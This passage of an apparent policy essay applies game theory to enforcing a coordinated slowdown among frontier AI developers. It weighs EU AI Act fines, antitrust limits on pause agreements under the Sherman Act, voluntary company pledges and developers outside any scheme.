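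Some violations are also hard to define. Anthropic's 14-day rule applies to research that makes future models more capable, but not to safety work, and Anthropic itself decides which category research belongs to. OpenAI has proposed capability tiers that a developer could enter only after proving that its safeguards are adequate. It would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist has acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Two developers could therefore disagree about which of them crossed a threshold first.

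False reports are a particular problem for the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism because one false report can use up the only fine. In the coordination game with 100 pieces and a fine of 3, choosing Safe against a rival on Fast has to save a developer more than 2. If evaluators wrongly report each developer in 1% of the pieces where it chose Safe, there is about a one-in-three chance that a false report has already triggered the fine by the 21st piece. Choosing Safe then saves slightly less than 2 on average, and the chain of eliminations stops. The version with ten pieces and a fine of 50 has a large enough margin to work at the same error rate.

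Errors also raise the cost of a scheme that fines every violation. Suppose a violation gains a developer 10, and evaluators catch half of all violations but also wrongly fine an honest developer 6% of the time. Cheating then raises the chance of a fine by only 44 percentage points, so deterring it takes a fine of about 23, and an honest developer expects to lose about 1.4 at each stage. If evaluators caught 90% of violations and wrongly fined honest developers only 1% of the time, a fine of just over 11 would be enough, and an honest developer would expect to lose only 0.1. Better evaluation therefore makes it easier to deter cheating and to persuade developers to join.

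### Who can fine, and how much

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act already allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, which equals about 11 days of revenue.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets evaluation, risk-reduction and reporting requirements for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act doesn't penalise a developer merely for moving quickly. A fine could therefore deter a developer from skipping a required evaluation to save time, but not from joining a race in which everyone completes the evaluations.

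Suppose a developer skips one and releases its model a few weeks early. Assume that the early release raises its revenue only until rivals catch up, that all the extra revenue is profit, and that the Commission is certain to impose the maximum fine once. The table shows the gain as a share of the developer's annual turnover, for comparison with the 3% limit.

| Head start | Revenue 10% higher | Revenue 25% higher | Revenue 50% higher |
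|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 6 weeks | 1.2% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 12 weeks | 2.3% | 5.8% | 11.5% |

The fine outweighs the gain in six of the nine cases, including all three with a two-week head start. If the developer sees only a 50% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine outweighs the gain in only three cases. Extra costs would make an early release less attractive, but customer loyalty could make it much more attractive. If loyal customers kept revenue 10% higher for a year, the gain would be 10% of annual turnover before costs.

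Investors' expectations could matter even more than sales. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. At Anthropic's valuation of about $1.5 trillion, a 0.1% rise in the company's value would offset that fine. However, investors do not seem to have considered Anthropic's six-week delay very costly. Its shares rose on the day Amodei published the second essay, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

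The AI Act's timetable allowed the Commission to impose these fines only from August 2026. The theory depends on what developers expect, and they therefore have little or no enforcement record from which to judge whether the Commission will impose them.

In the United States, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September to police themselves. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article from early December, found that Amodei's first essay had led to no new laws or real enforcement after eleven weeks. Amodei has since asked Congress for mandatory audits and government authority to block training or releases. A block could work where a fine is too small, because it prevents the developer from making the gain. According to UA.News, OpenAI's proposal does not explain what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

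### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

If governments do not act, developers could create their own scheme, but US antitrust law may prevent this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they usually treat an agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal per se, without considering its justification.

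An agreement to pause AI development could fall into the second group. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described four ways to organise a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead, a lawyer who studies AI policy, assessed the antitrust risk of each.

| Design | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
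| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract that commits them to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, and one failed test can make them all pause | Less clear, because the effect resembles an agreement |
| Legal requirement | The law tells developers when to pause | None, because they are obeying the law |

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that make a pause more likely to hold would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. These features are firm commitments by developers, verification of one another's conduct and consequences for cheating. A private version of the Abreu–Matsushima mechanism would have all three.

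Developers could argue that they had agreed to pause for the sake of safety, but that defence might fail. In an earlier case, a professional body for engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks courts might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company might have to spend years in court before it knew whether the defence would succeed.

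The first such case began on 18 September, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that some discussions would need an antitrust waiver. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said that his company did not intend to wait for one, and its policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their proven loss).

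Legal incentives in the United States may favour Fast, because a developer that agrees with its rivals to slow down risks treble damages and no federal law fines it for racing.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) proposes several remedies. One is to amend a law that partly protects joint research ventures by directing courts to apply the rule of reason and limiting damages to the actual loss. The law excludes agreements that restrict output, but Congress could allow them when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review. Another remedy is an exemption like the one that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. This would help developers warn each other about dangerous capabilities, but it might not cover an agreement to pause.

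The antitrust agencies could also act without Congress by issuing new guidelines on cooperation between competitors that cover AI safety. They withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. Developers can already ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan before they carry it out, though Felstead considers this more burdensome.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dispute that the companies need an antitrust exemption and call the request for one "a ruse". Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because the companies could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

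A legal requirement avoids most of these problems. If a regulator sets the standard and collects the fines, developers do not have to agree among themselves. A legal requirement would also be harder to escape through the side contracts discussed earlier, since courts generally refuse to enforce a contract to break the law.

### Promises without penalties

Without a law or an enforceable agreement, a slowdown depends on voluntary promises, which have a mixed record. In a 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow.

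Anthropic had made a firmer promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this change in a prisoner's dilemma, and no regulator could fine Anthropic for making it.

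In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A conditional promise is easier to keep than an unconditional one, but it doesn't settle who slows down first. If every developer waits for proof that the others have slowed down or paused, they can all continue playing Fast without breaking their promises.

Developers did more after Amodei's September essay. *We must slow the pace* (Financial Express, 2026) reported that Altman promised OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR. By the end of November, it had introduced its 14-day waiting period, delayed the next round of pretraining and paused the general release of new frontier models. It had also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, according to UA.News.

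This restraint had limits. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay and two more models on 9 November. It also continued smaller-scale research during the pretraining delay, and Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up for some of the lost time. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

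Even so, Anthropic accepted some delay while a major rival kept releasing models, which does not fit a simple prisoner's dilemma. One explanation is that Safe brings private benefits. Amodei argues that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit staff, and that rivals copy these practices when candidates cite them as a reason for turning down a job. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. Anthropic also says it used the delay to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and better protection against theft benefits the company itself. Benefits like these reduce the penalty needed to sustain Safe.

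A less favourable explanation is that Anthropic chose a delay that would do it little harm. The company decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume, and it can change the length of the waiting period. The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes does not. The delay lasted only a few weeks and applied to a single training run, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would hold back when it had much more to lose.

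### Companies and countries outside the scheme

Any scheme also has to deal with developers that do not take part. CoinGape quotes Amodei's estimate that leading US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead. Several such delays could eliminate it, and each would increase the pressure on US developers to abandon Safe.

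Anthropic says that an effective pause needs well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others have stopped. It has warned that a slowdown could make everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to advanced chips. Those restrictions could slow developers that a US regulator cannot fine.

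A phased slowdown might be easier for Chinese companies to accept than a sudden halt. A developer that is months behind gives up less by waiting two more weeks, and it benefits if the leaders wait too. But the leaders could object for the same reason, particularly if they expect the gap to close.

People also disagree about which companies domestic rules should cover. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Ya Libnan reports his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while small ones cannot. Amodei wants the rules to apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but would let a regulator set the threshold. A high threshold would spare small companies but could leave out downloadable models,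 which users can modify to remove safeguards.

Grace (2026) questions whether coordination is as difficult as people assume in *An easy coordination problem?*. Four of the people leading the race say AI poses a serious danger, and Grace thinks they could probably arrange a mutual pause and work out how to verify it if they tried. She also sees no obvious reason why China's leader would be impossible to persuade.

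Governments would also have to enforce such an agreement. The EU can fine a foreign developer that offers its models in Europe, but it has much less influence over one that does not. A penalty on that developer would depend on its own government, which might benefit from letting it stay on Fast.
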